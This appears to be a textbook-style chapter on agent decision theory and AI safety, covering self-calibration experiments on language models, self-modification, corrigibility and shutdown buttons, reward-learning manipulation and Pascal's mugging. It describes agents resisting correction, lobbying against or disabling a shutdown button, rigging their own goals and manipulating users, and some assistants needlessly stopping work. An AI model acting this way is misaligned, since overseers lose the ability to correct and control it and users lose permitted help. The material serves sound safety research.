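Suppose each day in a heated house is worth 1, and the controller could test a new valve setting. With probability 0.1 the setting would add 0.5 to every later day, and with probability r it would break the heating. With 100 days left, the test's expected gain is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5. If an engineer can fix a breakdown overnight, the test risks only one day, so the controller should run it however large r is. If a breakdown would be permanent, the test risks all 100 days, so the controller should run it only if r is below 0.05.

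That limit is the same with a thousand days left, because the possible gain and the possible loss grow together. The standard argument for exploring early, that there is plenty of time to benefit from what one learns, therefore does not support an irreversible test.

Information from other sources becomes more valuable instead. Suppose the controller thinks r is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2. The average, 0.1, is too high, so it leaves the valve alone. If a plumber could tell it the true value, it would run the test only if r was 0, and would then gain 5. There is a one-half chance of that, so the plumber's answer is worth 2.5. Simulations and the records of other machines can also provide such information. A small probe helps too when the harm grows with the size of the action, as in the case of the unknown sign, but some actions have no small version.

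Theorists often avoid the issue by assuming that an agent can always recover from its mistakes. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter dropped that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021). They proved that an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment will, under an assumption about the true environment, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. To rule out every dogmatic fear, the agent has to keep trying things, some of which may really be fatal. They propose instead an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and asks for the mentor's help more often when it expects to learn more. This agent is guaranteed only to do about as well as the mentor, but that is probably preferable where some mistakes are permanent.

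### Do language models know what they can do?

Before accepting a job it might fail, an agent needs to estimate its chance of success. In several recent experiments, researchers asked language models for this estimate and compared it with the results.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python problems, and separately had them attempt the problems. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve. More capable models were not generally better at this, although the Claude models improved with each step up in capability.

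The researchers then gave the forecasts consequences by offering a model nine contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for a wrong one. They chose the problems so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. It could see all its earlier results.

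After nine contracts, every model was still overconfident, even though it could not solve half of the problems. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and earned about nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its forecasts of success only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It had become more reluctant to take risks but no better at spotting the problems it could solve.

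Barkan and colleagues also worked out a utility function for each model from its choices. If a model with wealth w accepts contracts only when its stated chance of success is above p, then at exactly p it should be indifferent, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

For example, a model that needs a 60% chance of success when its wealth is 0 treats losing a dollar as 1.5 times as bad as gaining one is good. All the models were averse to risk, and their decisions were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility given the chances they stated. In terms of a two-part agent, they chose reasonably but had a poor model of themselves. The models' hidden reasoning had to be switched off for this experiment, because otherwise they could have solved the problem before giving the forecast.

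*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder programming tasks that need changes to several files. One copy of a model attempted each task. Another copy, which could read the files but not run or change anything, forecast whether the first would succeed. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

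| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast before the work | Average forecast after the work | Successes ranked above failures (before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 |

If each success scored 1 and each failure scored −1, GPT-5.2-Codex would expect to average 0.4 per task but would actually average −0.3. After seeing the finished work, all three models were slightly worse at ranking successes above failures, though the differences are within the margin of error. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% to 17% while the work was under way, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. Asking the models to look for bugs before forecasting made them less overconfident, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it only lowered all the forecasts by a similar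 amount, and simple statistical rescaling did much better.

Newer models err in different directions when they rate their own work. In *AgentTime* (2026), models rated their programming work without seeing the official tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points.

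Training can correct some of this. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model to state, at every step of a simulated household task, its probability c of finishing the task. The reward was 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward is highest when c is the true probability. If the true chance is 0.3, stating 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.79, and stating 0.9 gives 0.43. After training, the average gap between the forecasts and the actual success rates fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and using the forecasts to choose which tasks to attempt gave better results. The model had mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one.

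Even knowledge of which tasks are hard may not extend to new kinds of task. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) trained models that handle images to predict their own accuracy, then tested them on kinds of task not included in the training. The models had learned how accurate they were overall, but a model trained on its own record was no better at predicting which kinds would be hard for it than one trained on another model's record.

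Too little confidence can do just as much harm. *OptionWorld* (2026) tested six AI systems as long-term personal assistants and classified 1,936 of their failures. In 18.9% of these, the system assumed without evidence that it wasn't allowed to do something, and then waited or stopped. This error is harder to notice than wrongly accepting a contract, which ends in a visible failure that the model can learn from, because an assistant that never makes a request doesn't find out that it would have been granted. Some of the systems also stored their mistaken assumption in memory and kept acting on it.

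## When the effect runs through the agent's own later choices

Suppose an editor invites an AI agent to review a manuscript. A finished review is worth 100. If the agent accepts and never delivers, the result is −50, because the editor has waited for nothing. Declining is worth 0. Accepting has hardly any effect by itself, since everything depends on whether the agent then does the work. Its world model therefore has to predict its own conduct as well as the rest of the world. If p is the probability that the agent finishes once it has accepted, accepting scores

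100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

which is more than 0 only when p is above one third.

A reviewing agent as overconfident as Claude Opus 4.5 was in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues would expect to gain 46 from each review it accepted but would lose 9.5 on average. Claude failed because it lacked the ability, but an agent can also fail to finish a job it could easily do, because it chooses something else when the time comes.

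### What the agent could do and what it will do

Suppose the agent can write the review but has only a 20% chance of doing so, because more attractive jobs usually turn up. Accepting then scores −20. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed the human version of this case in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). Their Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book but would never get round to writing the review, and they argued that he should decline.

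Possibilists disagree. They hold that an agent should judge an action by the best course it leaves open. Accepting leaves open a result worth 100, because nothing outside the agent prevents it from finishing. If the agent may decline because it predicts its own laziness, it can use one fault to excuse another. A person who breaks every promise, for example, would be excused from ever making one.

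The usual reply is that the agent can't choose "accept and finish" today. It can only accept, and the editor is better off with a refusal than with a one-in-five chance of a review. We can blame the agent for being unreliable and still not want it to accept. If the agent can do something now that makes it more likely to finish later, it should score that option like any other. For example, blocking all other jobs might subtract 10 from the score but raise p to 0.9. Accepting and blocking other jobs would then score 85 − 10 = 75.

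The reply seems right for a machine that has to predict consequences. Under possibilism, the machine would use an accurate model of everything except itself. The Bellman equation is similar, because it assigns each state the value of the best later action. This is harmless as long as the later agent ranks outcomes as the present one does and searches for the best action equally well.

### Plans that the agent will abandon

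An agent is time-inconsistent if it ranks one plan highest today but will rank another highest later without learning anything new. The way it discounts the future can cause this even if its utility function never changes.

Suppose the review is due on day 12, when the agent gets either the 100 or the −50. On day 10 a quick job worth 60 will be available, and doing it leaves no time to finish the review. The table compares an agent that uses hyperbolic discounting, dividing a utility k days away by 1 + k, with one that uses geometric discounting, multiplying the utility by 0.9 for each day of delay.

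| Plan | Hyperbolic, day 0 | Hyperbolic, day 10 | Geometric, day 0 | Geometric, day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline, do the quick job | 5.5 | – | 20.9 | – |
| Accept and finish | 7.7 | 33.3 | 28.2 | 81.0 |
| Accept, then do the quick job | 1.6 | 43.3 | 6.8 | 19.5 |

On day 0, the hyperbolic agent prefers to accept the review and finish it, but on day 10 it will drop it. If it judges accepting by the best plan that could follow, it accepts and ends up with the worst plan in the table. If it predicts its own change of mind, it declines. It would also give up as much as 2.2, measured on day 0, to be locked out of the quick job.

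The geometric agent keeps the same ranking because the weights of all later days grow by the same factor between day 0 and day 10. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that when the weight depends only on the delay, only geometric discounting is consistent. Designers can also keep an agent consistent by attaching the weights to calendar dates. AIXI, for instance, counts every reward fully until a fixed end of its lifetime and ignores anything later.

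A planner with a moving window has preferences that change over time. If it counts only the next ten days, it gives no weight to day 11 today, but tomorrow it will count that day and may save fuel for it. By today's reckoning, that fuel is wasted. If the planner could edit its own code, it would gain by cutting tomorrow's window to nine days and the next day's to eight. Model predictive control also uses a moving window, but this causes no trouble because the controller cannot change the window's length.

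### Three ways to score a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents that do have such actions. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. (In a second version, the agent selects its next policy directly.) The agent can make any change at any time, which is more than a real machine could do. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and discounting is geometric.

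Suppose an agent at time t has the utility function uₜ. To score an action that includes a rewrite, it has to settle which utility function to use to evaluate the future and which policy it expects to follow then.

A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent judges every step by its current utility function, uₜ, and assumes it will keep following its current policy even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also judges by uₜ, but it predicts that after a modification it will follow the new policy.

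Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It sends moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the game and a reward. The reward depends on whether the move was legal and whether anyone has just won, and the agent's utility function returns this reward. The agent then discovers a bug in the interface that lets it send a certain command, instead of a move, to make its utility function return 1 in every situation.

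Suppose γ is 0.9, good play earns an average of 0.5 per step, and an agent that no longer cares about chess would earn 0.1. The rewrite takes effect after the current step.

| Agent | Leave the function alone | Rewrite it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | may care only about surviving |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | resists correction |

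The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well after the rewrite, so it is indifferent to the rewrite. The realistic agent counts 0.5 for the current step and 0.9 × 1 for a future of careless play, because it scores that future by its current utility function.

There is a separate theorem for each type of agent. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal whatever the history, because no policy can beat the maximum utility at every step. This is true even if the agent correctly predicts how its later self will behave. After the switch, it can choose any action. In the worst case, it acts only to stay switched on and to stop anyone from restoring the old function, but it might just as well not care whether it survives.

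For an ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in how they rewrite the agent have the same value, so it has no reason either to change itself or to avoid doing so. It may drive into a rock and wreck its computer because it expects to carry on as before. Everitt and colleagues think designers will often build such agents unintentionally, since in the standard framework an agent's actions affect only the world outside it.

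The third theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions, as judged by the original utility function. The proof goes step by step, assuming at each step that the agent has acted optimally so far. Suppose the agent is considering a successor that would choose badly after some possible percept. That percept has a positive probability, so the successor has a lower expected utility than one that never chooses badly, and the agent won't select it. The agent may still adopt harmless changes, such as a faster program that makes the same choices.

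The theorem covers only situations that the agent can reach. It assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite would do, calculates expected utility exactly, and is not changed by anyone else. It also assumes that neither the utilities nor the agent's predictions about the world depend on the record of its rewrites. These are strong assumptions, and a real agent that searched only a few steps ahead might well approve a rewrite whose damage appeared later. The theorem also does not rule out the agent keeping its utility function unchanged but tampering with the reward that the function takes as input.

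### What the theorem adds to Hibbard's

Hibbard had already proved that an agent which looks ahead in the realistic way won't modify itself (Proposition 4 in the work that proposed utilities over a learned model). He assumed a constant geometric discount, an environment that can't read or alter the agent's program, and an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement. He justified the last assumption on the grounds that nobody would take the trouble otherwise.

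The last assumption matters more than it seems to. In the chess example, the ignorant agent's two options tie at 5, so an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain leaves its utility function alone, but only because of how it breaks ties. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's statement therefore holds for ignorant agents too, since it establishes that at least one optimal policy never modifies the agent. They prove that, for a realistic agent, every optimal policy makes only harmless modifications, however it breaks ties. That result is more useful for safety because designers want to rule out harmful modifications, and the existence of one safe optimal policy doesn't do that.

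Hibbard also explains why keeping the utility function doesn't stop the agent from improving its predictions. An agent can't use its present model to find out that a different model would predict better, because any evaluation made with the present model assumes that model's predictions are correct. It has to compare the models' predictions with the record of what has already happened, which ordinary learning does anyway.

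Steve Omohundro argued informally in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goals, because future versions that share a goal are more likely to achieve it. The three theorems show that this argument depends on the agent foreseeing how a rewrite would affect its conduct and judging the result by its current goals.

### The price of a stable goal

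The same reasoning works against designers who made a mistake. Suppose an engineer mistypes the target temperature in a heating controller as 26 °C instead of 20 °C, so that U = −(T − 26)². If the engineer corrects it, the room will stay at 20 °C, which scores −36 an hour under the present function. A realistic controller that could foresee the correction and prevent it would do so. Ordinary heating controllers don't try to prevent corrections because their world models don't include the engineers who make them.

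Everitt and colleagues identify two further problems. Exploration lowers the utility the agent expects under its current beliefs, so a realistic agent that can edit its code has a reason to remove any rule that makes it explore. The agent may also remove its ability to learn what its goal should be, depending on how the designers set up that learning.

Suppose the controller doesn't know whether the occupant prefers 18 °C or 22 °C, and gives each a probability of one half. Asking her lowers the score by 1. If the designers start the controller with the average of the two utility functions and replace it with the right one when she answers, the controller uses the average function to decide whether to ask. That function gives 20 °C a score of −4, and gives both 18 °C and 22 °C a score of −8. Asking leads to 18 °C or 22 °C and so scores −9 in total, which means the controller will choose to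 delete its learning code and keep the room at 20 °C instead.

If the designers instead write a single function that penalizes the squared distance from whatever temperature she prefers, then her preference is an unknown fact about the world. Setting 20 °C without asking still scores −4, but asking scores −1 because the controller expects to get the temperature exactly right afterwards, so it asks. This changes only its beliefs, not its utility function.

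### Making the agent indifferent to correction

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues listed what designers would want from an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button and otherwise pursue its normal utility. It should have no incentive to prevent the press or to cause it. Any helper or successor it builds should obey the button too.

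*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulated a perfectly informed realistic agent that runs a car factory. Each petrol car is worth 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car is always worth 1. In each step, the agent can build ten cars of either kind, or nine petrol cars while lobbying for an earlier or later press. Without lobbying, people press the button after step 6. If lobbying had any effect, the agent used it to delay the press. When one step of lobbying gained two steps of delay, nobody pressed the button in the factory's 25 steps.

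Changing the rewards by hand hardly helps. The agent stopped lobbying when electric cars were worth exactly 2 after the press, but it lobbied for a delay when they were worth 1.5 and for an earlier press when they were worth 2.5.

In Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference method, the agent works out the balance itself. When someone presses the button, the agent receives extra utility equal to the value it would have expected under the old function minus the value it expects under the new one. If the factory ran forever with γ at 0.9, ten petrol cars a step would be worth 200 and ten electric cars 100, so the agent would receive an extra 100 and have 200 whether or not anyone pressed the button. In Holtman's simulations of this method, the agent never lobbied, however effective lobbying was, and switched to electric cars as soon as people pressed the button. *'Indifference' methods for managing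 agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes related methods that make an agent act as if some event could never happen, and notes that designers can use them without fully understanding what the agent's reward implies.

An agent that receives utility for shutting down may still try to prevent the shutdown if the amount is based on the wrong alternative. Suppose it expects a utility of 50 once someone is standing at the button, but 60 if it locks the door first. Giving it 50 for shutting down leaves it a reason to lock the door. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds this weakness in a simple version of indifference, in which the agent allows the shutdown only because avoiding it would slightly reduce its utility. The paper suggests giving the agent the utility it would expect if it avoided the shutdown altogether.

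A more serious objection is that an indifferent agent doesn't prepare for being switched off. Carey and Everitt (2023) explain in *Human Control* that it plans its early actions as if nobody would ever ask it to shut down. It therefore needn't maintain equipment that only matters in a shutdown, or make sure that the people in charge know enough to ask at the right time. If it can build a helper program with an off switch, worth 10 to its normal utility, or one without, worth 12, it builds the one without.

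Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, deals with the helper. The agent adds its normal utility in a world where an outside intervention ensures that nobody asks for a shutdown to its shutdown utility in a world where an intervention ensures that somebody does. It can't gain by influencing the request, because its calculation cuts the link from its own actions to the request, but it has to be ready for both worlds. If a helper that keeps running after a shutdown request loses 20, the helper without a switch scores 12 − 20 = −8 and the one with a switch scores 10. Carey and Everitt show that this method produces a safe agent only if we assume that an indifferent agent will leave people well enough informed, since it has no incentive either to mislead them about the button or to tell them what they need to know.

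Holtman replies that part of the problem with successors comes from models that place the utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it. His agent's function is part of the world, so a realistic agent has a reason to preserve all of it, including the compensation term and the instructions for after the button is pressed. In the simulations, the agent refused any change to its function that would have altered its later choices.

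Holtman's own tests show that this protection has limits. He added a magical cat that offers free petrol cars if the agent deletes the payment rule. The agent refused an offer of four cars but accepted one of six. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to its utility function raised the number of cars needed to about 5,000, but an agent with so large a penalty might devote a lot of resources to protection against meteorites, and anyone who threatened to alter its function could extort cars from it. The agent also pressed or disabled the button itself if doing so raised that step's output by 1%. Designers must therefore ensure that interfering with the button always lowers the agent's utility. Holtman claims that his full design meets all of the requirements in *Corrigibility* in a large class of worlds, but he mentions a later case in which an agent meets them and is still less open to correction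 than people would like.

### Making the agent uncertain about its utility

Another remedy gives the agent an incentive to accept correction. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent's task is to maximise a human's utility, which it doesn't know and has to infer from what she does. If she reaches for the agent's off switch, that is evidence that switching it off is better.

Suppose the agent has a plan that is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Carrying it out has an expected utility of 2, and switching off has a utility of 0. If the agent proposes the plan and lets her decide, and she always knows which case she is in, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad. This raises the expected utility to 6, so the agent has no reason to disable the switch. The agent needs no compensation, and unlike with indifference, it gains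 from keeping her informed.

If she decides wrongly with probability e, leaving the decision to her scores 6 − 10e, which is worse than going ahead once e is above 0.4. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that such an agent may ignore a shutdown command from someone who is likely to choose badly. The agent also has less reason to defer as it learns. If it becomes 95% sure that its plans are good, it should overrule her once her error rate is above 5%. When it has learned all it can about her utility, her command gives it no new information.

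This might be acceptable if the agent were right, since overruling a mistaken command would then help her, but people want an off switch mainly for the cases where the agent is wrong. If the designers gave it a set of possible utility functions without the true one, the agent may become very confident of a false one and treat her command as a mistake. Carey and Everitt accept that the method works in some toy problems, for example when the human always gives the best instruction, but conclude that a bad prior undermines it in exactly the cases that need correction.

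They also describe an agent that serves a person well without leaving her in control. A chatbot manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks, so she always gets what she wants. But if she came to value being obeyed, the chatbot would be useless to her.

Carey and Everitt therefore set a stricter standard. An agent meets it if it always obeys a shutdown request, ensures that the human makes one whenever continuing is expected to be worse for her, and can always shut down without harming her. The last condition rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable. An agent that meets all three conditions leaves her, on average, no worse off than a neutral outcome would. Designers could impose these conditions as constraints on whatever else the agent maximises, but two of them refer to the human's true utility, and designers who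 could specify that would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having other AI systems debate a plan in front of her or penalising effects that are large or irreversible.

### Steering what the utility will turn out to be

An agent that learns its utility from people while acting on it can also raise its score by influencing what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analysed this in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, using the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. If the parent answers "banker", the child's utility function becomes u_B, which is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while if the parent answers "doctor", it becomes u_D, which yields 1.

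The agent doesn't know its final utility function in advance, so it scores a policy π by the function it expects to end up with:

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) × Σᵤ P(u | h) × u(h)

Here h is a complete history, and P(u | h) is the designers' rule for what the agent counts as having learned from h. The agent's policy affects both how well it does and which utility function measures its performance.

Suppose the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father is certain to say "doctor". The child asks the mother, and so in effect chooses its own utility function. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. If asking the mother subtracts 1 under either function, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. The child knowingly loses 1 under every utility function it might have, u_B or u_D, to end up with the easier one.

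A learning process is unriggable if no policy can change the average of the utility functions the agent expects to learn. Everitt and Hutter's restriction on agents that learn from rewards similarly stops the agent from moving its average belief in a chosen direction. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss under every candidate function. But an agent can still have reason to manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is then given the goal of winning. Before the toss, the program can reverse the rule so that its goal will be to make the other side win. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it should favour, so the process is unriggable. The program reverses the rule anyway, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

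The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that facts about the world determine the right utility function and the agent can only discover them. If both parents always agree, asking either one reveals such a fact. If each answers independently at random, the process is still unriggable, but when the parents disagree, the answer depends on whom the child asks.

Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each move subtracted 0.1 from the reward. They took the mother's answer as correct.

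When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them, because until it asked, its utility stayed an even mixture of the two functions, under which the money was worth 5. It went straight for the money and scored 4.9 by its own reckoning, but −0.1 by the correct function. An agent that couldn't influence its goal fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother before taking the money, because its utility function changed only if she spoke. When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, it asked the father, who stood nearer. That scored 5.2 by its own reckoning and 2.45 by the mother's, compared with 5.0 for an agent that asked her.

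Hiding the utility function from the agent doesn't remove the incentive. In *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, Garcia (2024) proposes an agent that can't read part of its utility function and loses utility if it learns about that part. People would reveal something about the hidden part whenever they corrected the agent, so it should try to work out what its designers intend and avoid needing correction. Garcia hasn't tested the design and concedes that the agent's best strategy may be to change what the designers intend.

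Armstrong and colleagues' own remedy is to define the goal by something the agent cannot affect. An agent told to maximise the utility function that someone will write on a note in an hour's time can write the note itself. It gains nothing by doing so if the goal is instead the function that person would have written had the agent never been switched on. This construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable. In the grid example, the goal became whatever the mother would say if asked, and the agent used what it already knew about her answer.

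The designers still have to define "the mother" and "asking" in terms the agent's model can represent, and decide in advance what counts as evidence about the goal. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. The counterfactual version also discards some legitimate feedback. If people change their minds about the goal because they see the agent do something awful, their new opinion doesn't count, because they wouldn't have formed it if the agent had stayed switched off.

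## Very small chances of very large influence

Even if designers can fix an agent's goal and keep the agent from influencing it, the expected-utility rule can lead to choices that few people would endorse. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of people it helps. It can help 5 people for certain, or attempt something that has a one in 10¹² chance of helping 10¹⁵ people. The attempt has an expected utility of 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ = 1,000, so the agent chooses it and almost certainly helps nobody.

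The calculation is the same as for the heating valve that might be stuck, where a 5% chance of having any influence justified burning the fuel. But the controller could learn from experience how often valves stick. Here the sure gain has the higher expected utility only if the long shot's probability is below 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, and even at 10⁻¹² an agent would need about a trillion trials to see one success.

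Allowing for error doesn't help either. Suppose the agent thinks its estimate of 10⁻¹² is equally likely to be a thousand times too high or a thousand times too low. The average of 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁹ is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the attempt now scores 500,000.

### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any finite loss. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a version without infinities. A stranger claims that our universe is a computer simulation and that he has magic powers from outside it. He threatens to use them to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars.

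The arrows stand for repeated operations. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below it. The stranger's number has one more arrow and is vastly larger.

The threat is a problem for agents like AIXI, whose prior penalises a hypothesis only for the length of its program. A short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, so the prior lowers the hypothesis's probability somewhat for the magic powers but hardly at all for the number of victims. The expected loss from refusing is therefore enormous. A person would dismiss the threat, but a machine that runs this calculation has no separate common sense with which to reject the result.

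One objection is that the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people because he was paid, so the two possibilities cancel out. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky replies that they would have to cancel almost perfectly, to more decimal places than anyone could write down. The stranger's words are presumably slightly better evidence for one possibility than for the other, and with stakes this large, even a tiny difference decides the choice.

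*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) retold the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him magically the next day. Pascal values a happy day at 1 unit of utility and his wallet at the same. He gives the mugger a one in 10¹⁶ chance of keeping his promise. The mugger offers 10¹⁸ happy days, which are worth 100 units in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet for an expected gain of 99.

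Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal resists a simpler offer. He gives a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger would bring back 100 livres, but a much lower chance for 20,000. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger never objects to this, and suggests that belief should keep falling as the promised sum grows. Yudkowsky thinks 10¹⁸ is too small to cause trouble, because he would put the chance that a random stranger has magic powers below one in 10¹⁸. In his version, the number grows faster than an ordinary prior can shrink.

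*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. A friend advises Pascal to plan for the possibility that he has miscalculated his expected utilities, and the two discuss how much this would protect him from the next mugger.

### Sums that do not converge

The problem arises even if nobody makes a threat, because an agent that considers every computable environment, as AIXI does, already assigns some probability to hypotheses like the mugger's. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that if such an agent has an unbounded, computable utility function, the expected utility of every untested action is undefined. The proof has four steps.

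1. List all computer programs in order. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs when given the untested action as its input. For any computable function f, B(n) is greater than f(n) infinitely often.
2. For each program that produces an output, construct an environment that fits everything the agent has observed so far, but in which the untested action leads to a utility at least as large in size as that output. This is possible because the utility function is unbounded.
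3. The prior gives each of these environments at least some minimum probability that a program could calculate. The reciprocals of these minimum probabilities therefore grow no faster than a computable function.
4. B outgrows that function infinitely often, so there are infinitely many environments for which probability times utility is at least 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

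*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to policies for an agent that acts repeatedly. If the utility is unbounded both above and below, every policy, including "always leave the boiler off", has an undefined expected utility, so the agent cannot rank its policies.

This theorem assumes that utility depends only on the agent's percepts, as in the controller that scored its thermometer reading. De Blanc calls this perhaps his most questionable assumption, since it is like caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. The theorem does not cover a utility defined on states of the world, but such a utility may still have the problem.

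He lists three other solutions. Designers could give the agent fewer hypotheses. They could choose a utility that no program can compute, such as the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's percepts. This length is unbounded but still has a finite expectation. Or they could bound the utility, which he thinks may be simplest.

A real machine considers a finite list of hypotheses, so its sums are always finite. But the result may depend on which remote hypothesis is last on the list.

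### Bounding the utility

If the agent's utility can't go above 1,000, the one in 10¹² chance is worth at most 10⁻¹² × 1,000 = 10⁻⁹, and the agent helps the 5 people. When utilities lie between 0 and B, a chance at a gain of any size can outweigh a sure gain of c only if its probability is above c/B. Here that threshold is 0.5%, whatever number the mugger names. If B were 10¹⁵, the agent would again choose the one in 10¹² chance, so the protection depends on the size of the bound.

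A bound guarantees that expected utilities exist, but not that there is a best policy. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and 0 if it never presses it. Its utility is always below 1, but no policy is best, because pressing one step later is always better than pressing now. For this reason, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which generalises AIXI from rewards to utility functions, requires the utility to be continuous. This roughly means that two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. If there are finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step, a continuous utility is also bounded.

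Designers might also want a bound for safety. Suppose the utility of helping n people is

U = 1,000 × (1 − e^(−n/1000))

Helping the first 5 people adds almost 5 to the utility, and each further person adds slightly less. An agent with this utility is risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a sure result to a gamble with the same average. It might have to choose between helping 500 people for certain and making a risky attempt to seize enough resources to help a million. If its utility were n, the number of people helped, it would make the attempt whenever the chance of success was above 0.05%. With the bounded utility, the chance would have to be above 39%.

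Risk aversion without a bound on utility only increases the payoff a long shot needs to beat a sure gain. If the utility is the square root of n, the original long shot scores about 0.00003 and loses to the sure gain, but the same probability of helping 10³⁰ people scores 1,000 and wins. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) makes the same point about Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which adjusts the probabilities instead of the utilities. If the agent squares each probability, for instance, the mugger can still win by offering a larger payoff.

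The strongest objection to a bound on utility is that an agent close to it becomes nearly indifferent to further gains. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, heads brings 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10⁸⁰ years of happy life and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the bound, the agent picks the first gamble to avoid the extra second of misery.

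An agent can also bet on very unlikely possibilities when its utility is close to the bound. Suppose the utility above counts everyone who has ever been well off, and history books record 20,000 such people. The agent can choose an action that helps 5 more people if the books are accurate, or one that helps 1 person if they are forged. The first action would add only about 0.00000001 to utility if the books are accurate, while the second would add about 1 if they are forged. The agent will choose the second action if the probability of forgery is above one in 100 million. Counting only the people the agent has helped wouldn't solve this, because the agent can doubt its own records too.

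Bounding an agent's utility therefore doesn't by itself limit how much the agent will do. An agent that has probably reached its maximum can still raise its expected utility by checking its count again, or by guarding what it has achieved against ever less likely accidents, and it has no reason to stop if nothing else affects its utility.

### Penalising claims of great influence

The other approach is to adjust the probability. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that a hypothesis should lose probability in proportion to the number of people it would let the agent affect. If one decision determines the fates of N people, only a few of them can be in a position to make it. Before looking at any evidence, an agent should therefore assign a probability of only about 1/N to being in that position. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

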